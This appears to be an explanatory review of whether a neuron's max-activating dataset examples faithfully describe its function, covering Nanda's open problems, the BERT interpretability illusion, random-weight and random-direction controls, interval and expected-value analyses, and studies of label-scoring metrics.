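# Do max-activating dataset examples give a faithful picture of what a neuron does?

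## Max-activating examples and the questions about them

A neuron's max-activating examples are the inputs from a dataset on which its activation, the number it outputs, is highest. Researchers usually read ten or twenty of them, look for something they share, and use that as the neuron's label, such as "text in base 64" or "numbers that count people". The method takes little effort and works on any model whose internals a researcher can record. But it ignores nearly all of the neuron's behavior, because the neuron has an activation on every input and the examples show only the highest ones. In a list of open problems from 2022–23, Neel Nanda, a researcher in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse engineer neural networks), asked whether such a label holds over a neuron's whole activation range, meaning all the values it takes over a dataset, and whether it matches the neuron's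 effect on the model's output.

### What a neuron computes

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads that vector and adds to it. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each token's vector separately and hold about two-thirds of the parameters.

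A neuron is one entry of an MLP layer's hidden state, after the activation function. It has an input vector w_in and an output vector w_out, both of them directions in the residual stream. If r is the residual stream at some token, then:

- activation = Act(w_in · r)
- what the neuron adds to the residual stream = activation × w_out

The dot product measures how far r points along w_in. The activation function, Act, leaves large positive values almost unchanged and flattens most negative ones to about zero. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector, w_out, and the layer's output is the sum of these contributions. A neuron's top examples give information only about its activation, not about what w_out does later in the model.

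Many language models use an activation function called GELU. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced it with SoLU, which multiplies each value by its softmax over the layer. Large values therefore suppress small ones, so the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). The researchers hoped this would push each neuron towards a single feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents.

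The highest activation is harder to interpret in newer models such as Llama, OLMo and Gemma, because their gated neurons have two input vectors. The activation is a product of two terms, Act(w_gate · r) and w_in · r, and either can be positive or negative. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) therefore collects separate examples for each of the four sign combinations. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B has an output vector that points towards the token "again". Where both terms are positive, Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern, and the two strongest activations fell on "door" and on the end of "volcanoes". Where both are negative, the product is also positive but much smaller, and they found a clear pattern in which "again" was often the correct next token, as after "once". A list of the highest activations would have missed this pattern. They had already studied this neuron's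 weights, and it is only one neuron, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

### How researchers collect the examples

The procedure is to run the model over a corpus, record each neuron's activation at every token, and keep the texts with the highest values. Nanda did this for 25 language models and published the results on a website, Neuroscope, which has a page of 20 texts for each neuron. In one of his examples, neuron 456 in a one-layer SoLU model activates on "the" after "love" in what look like the comment sections of arts-and-crafts blogs.

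Garde, Kran and Barez (2023), in *DeepDecipher*, describe the data behind Neuroscope. Each text is 1,024 tokens long. Depending on a model's training data, Nanda ran it over 9 billion tokens of the web corpus OpenWebText, 2 billion of a mixed corpus called the Pile, or 1.4 billion tokens of web text plus 0.3 billion of Python code. For a model run on the Pile, a neuron's 20 peak tokens are therefore one in 100 million of the tokens it processed. Garde and colleagues built a tool that combines Neuroscope with two automatic ways of describing neurons. They warn that all of these rely on max-activating examples, and that a neuron's behaviour on those examples may not be representative.

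In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to read the examples and write labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Over 1,000 of the labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took this score to mean that a label accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour, so even the standard for a good label was about strong activations.

Gerstner and Schütze note that Neuroscope has not kept up with newer models. Its nearest successor is Neuronpedia, whose pages show a unit's top activations, the density of its activations, and its "top logits". Logits are the scores a model gives to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities, and the top logits are those the unit raises most. In November 2026 Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations.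 One of the platform's labelling methods, *np_max-act-logits*, gives the labelling model the 24 tokens around each peak and the top ten logits, which add a little evidence about outputs. Other recent methods still start from strong activations. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes MaxAct*, which stores a unit's 1,000 highest activations and draws 15 of them at random. *NeuronScope* (2026), which is unrelated to Neuroscope, aims at neurons with several meanings, and it also starts by writing explanations from high-activation texts.

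### What Nanda claims for the technique

Nanda calls using max-activating examples "somewhat unreliable but useful". If a neuron's top texts share a pattern, he takes that as fairly good evidence that the model represents the feature and that the neuron responds strongly to it. He does not take it as evidence that the neuron is monosemantic (responding to only one feature) rather than polysemantic (responding to several unrelated ones).

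Even the modest claim can be wrong if it is worded carelessly. A reader may label a neuron "cutlery" when it responds only to forks, or "romance novels" when it responds to fiction in general and the dataset happened to hold mostly romances. Nanda also imagines a neuron that fires at the end of "Eiffel Tower", which the model receives as four tokens, "E", "iff", "el" and " Tower". Deleting either word stops the neuron from firing, and deleting everything before them changes nothing. Both results support the label, but the neuron might still ignore "el", which only a token-by-token test would reveal. Nanda advises writing new inputs, some that should activate the neuron and some that should not, to try to refute the label. In problems 9.8 and 9.9, he asks for neurons whose obvious explanation is wrong and whose true explanation is much simpler or much more complex.

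### Three senses of "faithful"

Distinguishing three meanings of "faithful" makes his other questions clearer. A label may hold on other data, so that top examples from a different corpus lead to the same label. It may hold at weaker activations, so that the property it describes is present when the neuron fires moderately as well as when it fires hardest. Or it may match the neuron's causal role, which is the effect of its activation on the model's output.

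In 2021, researchers reported neurons in BERT, an earlier language model, that looked monosemantic on any one dataset but showed a different pattern on each. In Problem 9.58, Nanda asked whether his own SoLU models, which were trained on both web text and Python code, would show the same thing. He wrote that taking the examples from the model's own training data partly helps, but he considered the underlying problem real.

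The central question about weaker activations, Problem 9.44, is whether any neurons are mostly monosemantic across their entire range. Nanda suggested looking at features that a program can detect, such as with a text-matching rule or a code parser, because nobody can read a whole range by eye. Problems 9.40 and 9.41 are about the distribution of a neuron's activations, how heavy its upper tail is, and whether heavy tails go with monosemantic neurons. Problem 9.62 is to read the top thousand or so examples and see whether a neuron has bands, with different meanings at different activation strengths.

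Problem 9.52 is to find a better measure of monosemanticity than the one Elhage and colleagues used in 2022. Evaluators drawn from that team looked at about 20 snippets per neuron for one to two minutes, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They marked a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. In models of up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons passed in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. At 64 layers, 33% and 42% passed. One evaluator, apparently less willing than the others to ignore small activations, passed only about 20% in the ordinary models. Cases where the pattern was present but the neuron didn't fire appeared only by chance within a snippet, so a neuron that fired on only some instances of its supposed feature could still pass.

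Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had grown more pessimistic about the measure. They had hoped that neurons with one meaning at high activation would tend to have one meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least once researchers optimise for clean top activations.

On causal role, problem 9.10 is to determine how well the pattern in a neuron's examples agrees with its logit attribution, the set of next tokens its output vector makes more or less likely, and 9.11 is to explain the cases where they disagree. Problem 9.49 is to rank texts by how much the neuron adds to the logit of the correct next token, then compare that ranking with the ranking by activation. Examples and output sometimes agree, as in a neuron Elhage and colleagues described in a one-layer model. It fires on base64, which encodes data as strings of mixed letters and digits, and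 its output weights raise the probability of mixed-case fragments and lower that of common English words. The check is unusually strong here because a neuron in a one-layer model has no effect other than this direct one on the logits. In deeper models a neuron can also act through later layers, and Nanda cautions that logit attribution will miss neurons that work by suppressing wrong tokens.

### A worked example

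Nanda guessed that the BERT result arose because several features can activate one neuron with different strengths, and a list of top examples shows only the strongest of those present in the dataset. In a hypothetical corpus of a million tokens, property A occurs on 100 tokens and produces an activation of 10, while property B occurs on 10,000 tokens and produces an activation of 3. The two never occur on the same token, and the activation is zero on all others.

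| | Tokens | Activation | Share of firings | Share of summed activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property A | 100 | 10 | 1% | 3% |
| Property B | 10,000 | 3 | 99% | 97% |

The top 100 tokens are all A, so a careful reader labels the neuron "A" whether they read 20 examples or 50. The label has perfect sensitivity, because the neuron fires every time A is present, but its specificity, the proportion of firings on which A is present, is 1%. *Circuit Insights* cites earlier work in which using more than five to ten top samples brought little improvement, as one would expect if the extra samples come from the same end of the activation range.

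If we remove A from the corpus, the top 20 examples are all B, and an equally careful second reader labels the same neuron "B". But if every corpus the two readers try contains at least 20 instances of A, they will both write "A" each time, even though B still accounts for most of the firings. Checking that a label is stable across datasets therefore doesn't establish that it holds at weaker activations.

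Random sampling has the opposite problem and usually misses A. Twenty draws from the neuron's 10,100 firings include no A about 82% of the time. MaxAct* draws 15 examples from the top 1,000, which here would be 100 cases of A and 900 of B. Its sample would usually include both, but only because the cut-off happens to suit these numbers.

None of this shows how the neuron affects the model's output. The neuron adds 10 × w_out on A and only 3 × w_out on B, but B supplies most of the total because it occurs more often. The smaller addition might have no effect on later layers, or other neurons might cancel it, in which case "A" would be a fair account of what the neuron does for the model. It might also determine the next word in thousands of places. Finding out requires an intervention such as ablation, which means setting the activation to zero or another fixed value and observing how the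 output changes.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The usual explanation for a neuron like this one is superposition, in which the layer represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Rare features can share a neuron with little interference because they seldom occur together. A and B never occur together, so they interfere as little as any pair could.

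Elhage and colleagues found a hint of superposition in their own 2022 results. SoLU by itself made the models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. An extra normalisation step after it, which rescales the layer's values, restored the lost performance. They came to suspect that this step let superposed features through in the smaller activations. If so, the top examples had become cleaner partly because the mixture of features had moved to smaller activations, which their evaluators did not examine.

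Superposition also led many researchers to stop labeling neurons and turn to sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set. Each feature has an activation on every token, as a neuron does, and researchers label it the same way, from its top examples. Much of the later evidence on whether such labels are faithful therefore comes from autoencoder features. Because autoencoders aim to separate features that share neurons, a weakness in top-example labels that persists for autoencoder features probably affects neurons too, but a label's success on an autoencoder feature is weaker evidence that a neuron's label can be trusted.

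Researchers have since returned to using neurons as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and traced the causal pathways of a model's computation directly through neurons.

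## What happens when the dataset changes

The sentences that most activate neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, follow a different pattern in each dataset. Among questions from the website Quora, they ask what a song means, such as one by Eric Clapton or Johnny Cash. In Wikipedia passages, they begin with a date and recount an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In novels, they describe a character taking out an object, such as a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, called this an "interpretability illusion" because the top sentences from any one dataset suggest a clear meaning that the other datasets don't support.

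### The BERT experiment

The researchers ran an unmodified BERT over 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT adds a special token to the start of each input. They used that token's final vector, which has 768 entries, as a summary of the sentence and treated each entry as a neuron. They also picked random directions in the same space and ranked the sentences by their vectors' dot products with each direction.

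Annotators then read sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the ten that most activated a neuron, the ten that most activated a random direction, or ten picked at random. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Average sentences fitting the pattern |
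|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.1 |

Top-activating sentences clearly have more in common than random ones. But at least one annotator saw a pattern in 52% of the random sets, so a researcher labeling neurons without a second annotator is more likely to mistake a coincidence for a pattern than the 14% suggests.

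The patterns often changed from corpus to corpus. After merging descriptions that meant the same thing, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. A neuron with one stable label would have a count of 1. The sample is small, and the 25 "neurons" may be 25 sets of sentences from fewer neurons, because the counts for the separate corpora add up to 25.

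### What the random directions imply

A random direction mixes all 768 entries in arbitrary proportions, so we have no reason to expect BERT to use it for anything in particular. Yet the top ten sentences for a random direction shared a pattern as often as those for a neuron did, and about as many of the ten fit the pattern. A visible pattern therefore doesn't show that a neuron is a meaningful unit of the network. If 80% of a layer's neurons look interpretable, that figure is little evidence about neurons until someone has tried the same procedure on random directions in the same layer.

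This weakens Nanda's inference that a neuron responds strongly to a feature if its top examples share a pattern. If song questions appear together at the top of a list, BERT probably does represent them as similar. But a random direction can respond strongly to them too, so a strong response doesn't distinguish the neuron from a random direction. The experiment doesn't show that neurons are meaningless, because a neuron could have a real function in the network and still look no better than a random direction on this test.

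### Why the patterns change

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes. One is that each corpus covers a narrow and peculiar part of language. A linear classifier could identify which of the four corpora a sentence came from, with high accuracy, using only the sentence's vector. The corpora therefore occupy mostly separate regions of BERT's space, so the kinds of sentences furthest along any direction differ between corpora.

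That explains why the patterns differ. To explain why there are patterns at all, the researchers pointed to local clustering, meaning that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. If the sentence furthest along a direction is about a song, its neighbors are probably about songs too, and some of them will also be near the top. The top sentences then share a theme even if the direction has nothing to do with songs.

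To test this, they compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbors in the corpus. The more the two distributions overlapped, the higher the "locality score". It averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not, as one would expect if the patterns came from clusters. Both scores are small, so the evidence is the difference between them. That difference was in the same direction in all four corpora, but in the two Wikipedia ones it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.09 and 0.06).

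The last cause is annotator error. The six annotators reported between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction, so they may have imagined some of the patterns.

The researchers also considered whether a few unusual sentences produced the whole effect. In the Quora data, one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of top-ten places. Several of these outliers are questions about songs or television shows and contain quotation marks, much like the questions at the top of neuron 221's list. A top example can therefore reflect how unusual a sentence is as well as what the neuron detects. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1% of sentences, and when they left out the most distant 10%.

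### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Clustering need not be the whole explanation, and Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguished three ways in which BERT might represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. Moving along it from any starting point leads to more and more sentences with that concept.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region that one corpus occupies.
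- A local concept is a cluster with no direction. Sentences about mathematics may lie close together without any direction along which mathematics steadily increases.

Only a global concept would justify a label that holds on every corpus. To look for global concepts, the researchers used single tokens as stand-ins for concepts. They sorted each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a token became steadily more or less common from the lowest group to the highest. They did this for 915 tokens that were frequent in all four corpora. Within one corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron–token pairs had such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance, but only 1.9% of pairs had one in all four corpora.

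The drop from about a quarter to 1.9% suggests that most of these trends are specific to a particular corpus. Some global directions do seem to exist, though, because about 1.6% of pairs moved in the same direction in all four corpora, compared with the roughly 0.06% that the single-corpus rates would give if the corpora were independent. The tokens that most often had trends were mainly quotation marks and common words such as "can", "is" and "was", which a reader would not pick out as a theme in ten sentences. A direction might also combine ten global concepts, in which case its top ten sentences could contain one example of each and look unrelated.

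### Nanda's explanation

Nanda guesses that several features share a neuron and that each corpus shows only the strongest of them. This explanation relies on directions instead of clusters. It would also account for the random directions, because a feature will usually have some component along a direction picked at random. The BERT experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, since the token trends give some support to directions and the locality scores give some to clusters.

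Nanda's partial remedy was to take the examples from the model's own training data. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of novels, and two of neuron 221's three patterns, the dated events and the objects taken from pockets, come from those kinds of text. Pooling the two sources would give a single list, but it might omit one of the patterns.

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues also compared the ranges of each neuron's top ten activations for every pair of corpora. The ranges overlapped in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten top sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other did, so a top-ten list from the two corpora together would contain sentences from only one.

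### How far the result reaches

The experiment doesn't show how common the illusion is among MLP neurons. An entry in BERT's sentence summary has no activation function of its own, so there is less reason to expect a feature to line up with it than with a neuron inside an MLP layer. The entry also summarizes a whole sentence, while an MLP neuron fires on particular tokens, which gives the reader a more precise clue. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at two earlier layers and believed the illusion occurred there as well, but they left token-level vectors to later work. Nanda's Problem 9.58 is to run the same test on his SoLU models, which would cover MLP neurons, but nobody seems to have published an attempt.

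Some neurons may be less affected by a change of dataset. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote a particular next token, and argued that they probably behave consistently because their function doesn't depend on the context. Its sets of top prompts also came from at least two parts of the Pile. The paper conceded that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

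In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, a 2023 follow-up on BERT, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues examined whether any real text could reveal what a neuron responds to most. For each of 924 units, they used optimization to construct an input vector that activated the unit as strongly as possible. These vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best single word in BERT's vocabulary produced 1.3, or about 3% as much. Baeumel and colleagues concluded that word-based explanations are probably unfaithful. But the optimized vectors don't correspond to any word, and BERT never receives them in normal use, so a label that covers only real text may be all a researcher needs. They also tested words one at a time, so a phrase or sentence might have come closer to the maximum.

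The most relevant measurement for MLP neurons comes from *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026), which studied the code model OpenCoder-1.5B, though it measured average responses rather than top examples. For each of 188 elements of Python, such as the "for" loop, Wilam generated prompts that contained the element and varied everything around it, including variable names, nesting, length and nearby code. An element's profile consisted of each neuron's average response, corrected for its response to the same token in other roles. Wilam generated the prompts twice to see how much a profile changed by chance. Changing the proportions of the surrounding material moved the profiles by a median of 2.34 times that amount. So the choice of text affects which neurons seem to respond to a loop, and by how much, even within a single programming language. Wilam argues that any description of a neuron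 applies to a particular population of inputs, which the researcher should state.

### Changing the corpus for autoencoder features

Two 2026 studies changed the text used to label or test autoencoder features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had a language model label features in two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and scored how well the labels predicted activations. They did this on four corpora (the Pile, the web corpus C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code) with four scoring methods. For each method, they calculated a reliability coefficient, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. Values below 0.5 count as poor. Across the four corpora, the coefficient ranged from 0.03 to 0.15 for Pythia and from 0.02 to 0.41 for Apertus.

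A feature that scores well on Wikipedia and badly on code may respond to something that code doesn't contain. But on one scoring method, the ten best-scoring features from the Pile and the ten best from C4 overlapped less than two random sets of ten would. Missing content can't easily explain that, because both corpora consist largely of general text. Average scores changed little from one corpus to another, so they didn't reveal the difference.

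These numbers don't cleanly replicate the BERT result, however, because the scores were about as unreliable when van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples from the same corpus, with coefficients between −0.08 and 0.35. Each corpus sample contained only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, far less text than Neuroscope used, so sampling noise could account for much of the difference. The wording of the labels also stayed similar across corpora, according to two automatic measures, which might mean that these features, unlike BERT's neurons, keep their meaning when the corpus changes. But short descriptions that a model writes in one style can score as similar on such measures even when they name different things.

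A label can also name the right concept but not hold for all text that expresses it. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used 300 sentences in several languages to test features of the model Gemma-3-27B whose Neuronpedia labels describe a topic or meaning. Serbian is a useful test case because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert between them without changing a word. The features failed to fire on the Serbian version of a sentence up to four times as often as on an English rewording, and on the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one.

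These are failures of sensitivity, which top examples from mostly English text wouldn't reveal. The fourfold figure is probably too high as a general estimate, because Karne selected features that had already fired on the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase. Karne also recorded activations only at the last token, so a feature that fired only earlier in the sentence counted as a miss. The selection of features favored neither version of Serbian, so the comparison between alphabets doesn't depend on it.

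### Networks with random weights

Bolukbasi's random directions came from a trained network, so a stricter control removes the training as well. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in a one-layer transformer. This kept the same weight values but destroyed whatever the model had learned that depended on their arrangement. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of them. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure than the text alone could supply.

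Automatic scores in larger models show the difference less clearly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained autoencoders on the randomized models, and had a language model label the features. In many settings the labels scored about as well as those for the trained models, although the gap was wider in small models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared. This suggests that much of a label's score can come from token identity, which a random network preserves. The random models' features tended to fire on one or a few tokens, while the trained models' features became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

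The label on such a feature may be accurate, as when a feature that fires on "nature" is labeled "nature", but it doesn't describe anything the network has learned. An accurate label is therefore no evidence that a researcher has found part of the model's learned computation. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score can't rule out the possibility that features from trained models are artifacts.

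Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained model but made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, a fixed random direction determined what each feature responded to, and training could change only the feature's firing threshold and output. This is close to the random directions of the BERT experiment. The partly random autoencoders had a label score of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. But some of them were less random than that version. In another, training could move each feature's output direction away from its random starting point as long as the cosine similarity between the two stayed at 0.8 or more, which leaves considerable room for learning.

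Bricken and colleagues proposed looking at outputs to separate the model's contribution from the data's. An autoencoder's training doesn't depend on what later parts of the model do with the activations, so they argued that if a feature's effect on the next token matches its label, the match must reflect something about the model. But tests of outputs can need a random baseline too. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether editing features changes the model's behavior in a precise way, and found that their partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

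## What the weaker activations show

Top examples are all strong activations, and random samples of a neuron's firings are mostly weak ones. To test a label over the whole activation range, researchers give each part of the range the same number of examples:

1. Run the model over a dataset and record the neuron's activation on every input.
2. Divide the range from the lowest activation to the highest into intervals of equal width.
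3. Draw the same number of inputs at random from each interval.
4. Have someone who can't see the activations judge whether each input fits the label.
5. Plot the share that fits against the activation level.

If a label fits the inputs at every strength at which the neuron fires, the line stays near 100%. For the neuron in the earlier worked example, the label "A" would fit every input in the interval around 10 and none in the interval around 3. The plot measures specificity at each activation level, but it is a poor measure of sensitivity, because inputs that have the property but don't activate the neuron are hard to see among the far more numerous other inputs near zero.

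### Curves, public figures and flags

In 2020, researchers plotted how strongly different images activated a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects curves of one orientation. One of them sorted more than 800 images by hand. The strongest activations came from clear curves, and the weaker ones from imperfect curves, which were too flat or at the wrong angle. Other images that activated the neuron seemed unrelated to curves, but when the researchers traced which parts of an image had excited the neuron, they often found subtle curves that the labeler had missed. This neuron's weak activations therefore usually came from poorer examples of the curves it detects.

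*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. One of its neurons responds to Donald Trump. The researchers labeled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. At activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. Images of associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated the neuron more weakly. The label "Donald Trump" is therefore accurate for the strongest activations but too narrow for weaker ones, although the weaker images are at least connected to him.

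Another CLIP neuron, which responds to part of Africa, changes more abruptly. It fires most strongly on flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium strength, which is much more common, it seems to respond mostly to people's ethnicity. Goh and colleagues suggested in 2021 that almost any picture of a person contains weak evidence about a region, while a flag is rare but strong evidence. On that view, the neuron has one meaning, and the top examples show only its clearest cases. This was the first neuron in which they had seen a distinct change between medium and strong activations, but they had studied only a few neurons this closely. Nanda's Problem 9.62 is to find more neurons that respond to different things at different activation levels.

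### The expected value plot

A count of firings gives a weak activation as much weight as a strong one. But what a neuron adds to the residual stream is proportional to its activation. The 2020 study of curve neurons therefore also weighted each activation by its size. If p(a) is the proportion of inputs on which the activation is a, then:

- height of the ordinary plot at a = p(a)
- height of the expected value plot at a = a × p(a)

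The second quantity, summed over all levels, is the neuron's average activation. The plot therefore shows how much each level contributes to that average, and coloring it by category shows how much each kind of input contributes.

For the curve neuron, strong activations were too rare to see on the ordinary plot. On the expected value plot, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The true share may be higher, because the labeler missed some subtle curves. In the worked example, though, A's share stays tiny even after weighting.

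### Interval scores for neurons and features

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues criticized their own earlier work for concentrating on top examples. In the new study, they divided each unit's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals. One of the researchers, working as a blinded annotator, formed a hypothesis about what each unit responded to and scored intervals against it. The score reflected the annotator's confidence, how specific the hypothesis was, and how well it matched both the activations and the output weights.

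The annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and autoencoder features. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

The typical neuron in this 2023 study therefore had no label to test at weaker activations. The result comes from one annotator and a one-layer model with 512 neurons, so it may not describe larger models. It also doesn't show how many neurons have a label that is clear at their strongest activations but fails at weaker ones. For features, the hypotheses fit the higher activation intervals better than the lower ones, so even units that seem monosemantic become harder to interpret as their activations weaken.

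### The Arabic-script feature

Nanda suggested studying properties that a program can detect, and Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 with a feature that responds to Arabic script. Their program estimated from the characters in the text whether each token was Arabic script.

| Tokens | Share that are Arabic script |
|---|---|
| All training data | 0.13% |
| Feature barely active | 25% |
| Feature active at any level | 81% |
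| Activation above 5 | 98% |

The label "Arabic script" fits almost all strong activations but only 25% of the weakest. That 25% is still about 190 times Arabic script's share of the training data, so even the weakest activations are evidence of Arabic script.

The other 75% could have several explanations. The program may have missed some Arabic text. For a DNA feature, all but two of the disagreements in a sample were real DNA that the program had rejected, for example because it contained a space. For a Hebrew feature, the apparent errors at strong activations were often spaces and punctuation, which belong to no particular script.

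The autoencoder may also have learned a direction at a slight angle to the one the model uses, in which case unrelated inputs would produce small activations. Later evidence makes this more plausible. Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on synthetic data with known features, and they recovered only 9% of those features while explaining 71% of the variance.

Finally, the feature may really be somewhat polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues accepted that some polysemanticity could be hidden in their features' low activations. Only this explanation would mean that the label leaves out part of what the model represents with the feature.

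The expected value plot supports the label under all of these explanations. Arabic tokens make up 81% of the firings and are more common among strong firings than weak ones, so they must account for more than 81% of the summed activation. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its activation, so most of its effect also comes from Arabic text. Bricken and colleagues thought larger activations probably have larger effects in deeper models too, but they had no conclusive argument for this.

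Weak activations make up a small part of the Arabic feature's summed activation but 97% of the hypothetical neuron's in the worked example, which explains the contrast between the two. A plot of how well a label fits at each activation level is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common each level is.

### How label scores treat weak activations

Judging intervals by hand is slow, and most quicker tests, including the one Elhage and colleagues used in 2022, depend heavily on strong activations.

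OpenAI's 2023 score for labels is the correlation between a neuron's real activation on each token and the activation a language model predicts from the label. OpenAI calculated it on a mixture of top examples and random text. As Bricken and colleagues pointed out in 2023, a unit that rarely fires will have zero activation on most random text, so for such a unit the score mainly tests whether the label can separate large activations from zero. They drew half of their own scoring examples from across the activation range instead.

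The worked example shows how misleading the mixture can be. Suppose we score the label "A" on the 25 tokens with the highest activations and 25 random ones. The top 25 are all A, and there is a 78% chance that the random 25 contain no B. In that case, the label predicts every activation correctly and scores 1. Over all million tokens, the label's correlation with the neuron's activation is only 0.32, compared with 0.95 for the label "B".

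Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 measures of label quality. They started with labels that described a neuron well and altered the list of inputs to which each label applied. Removing half of the list at random imitated a label that was too narrow, and doubling it with random inputs imitated one that was too broad. A sound measure should give the altered label a lower score, and to pass, a measure had to do so for more than 90% of neurons. These are four of the results on real neurons:

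| Measure | Score fell when label was too narrow | Score fell when label was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Share of strongly activating inputs that fit the label | 98.7% | 0% |
| Share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron strongly | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |

A reader who checks a label against top examples is using the first measure. It never detected a label that was too broad, such as "cutlery" for a neuron that responds only to forks, because it leaves out inputs that fit the label but don't activate the neuron. Correlation on top and random inputs has a similar weakness. When a property is rare, doubling the number of inputs that count as having it seldom affects the few random inputs in the sample. Oikarinen and colleagues think this weakness is why a 2023 audit by Huang and colleagues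 found serious errors in labels that OpenAI's method had scored highly.

Only five of the 18 measures passed every test: correlation on all inputs, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, and two measures of overlap, F1 and intersection over union. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's last layer. Correlation on all inputs scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect, and correlation on top and random inputs scored 0.66.

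The test for narrow labels is probably too easy for measures that rely on strong activations to pass. It removes inputs from the list at random, so about half of the strongest examples no longer fit the label, and the score of even a measure that uses only those examples will drop. A label written from top examples instead fits all of the strongest inputs and leaves out weaker ones, which such a measure hardly samples.

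### Labels written from the whole range

If labels written from top examples miss the weaker activations, labels based on the whole range should score better on a sound measure. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared five labeling methods on 200 neurons from two image classifiers. In earlier crowdsourced studies, people had usually judged whether a label fitted a neuron's top images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) had asked people to predict which images would strongly activate a neuron, but from example images rather than written labels.

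In the 2025 study, raters marked the images that contained what the label named, and the researchers estimated the correlation between its presence and the neuron's activation over the whole dataset. Uniform sampling and simpler ways of combining ratings would have cost about $108,000. The researchers reduced this to $720 by choosing the most informative images and combining the ratings more efficiently.

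The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of 0.19, and the others had between 0.12 and 0.16. The researchers think it probably did best because it was the only one of the five designed to explain the whole range of activations. Another difference is that Linear Explanations chose its labels with the help of SigLIP, a model that matches images and text, which the researchers also used to select images and interpret the ratings. When they interpreted the ratings without SigLIP, the lead over the next-best method narrowed, with correlations of 0.178 against 0.158 for one classifier and 0.151 against 0.123 for the other.

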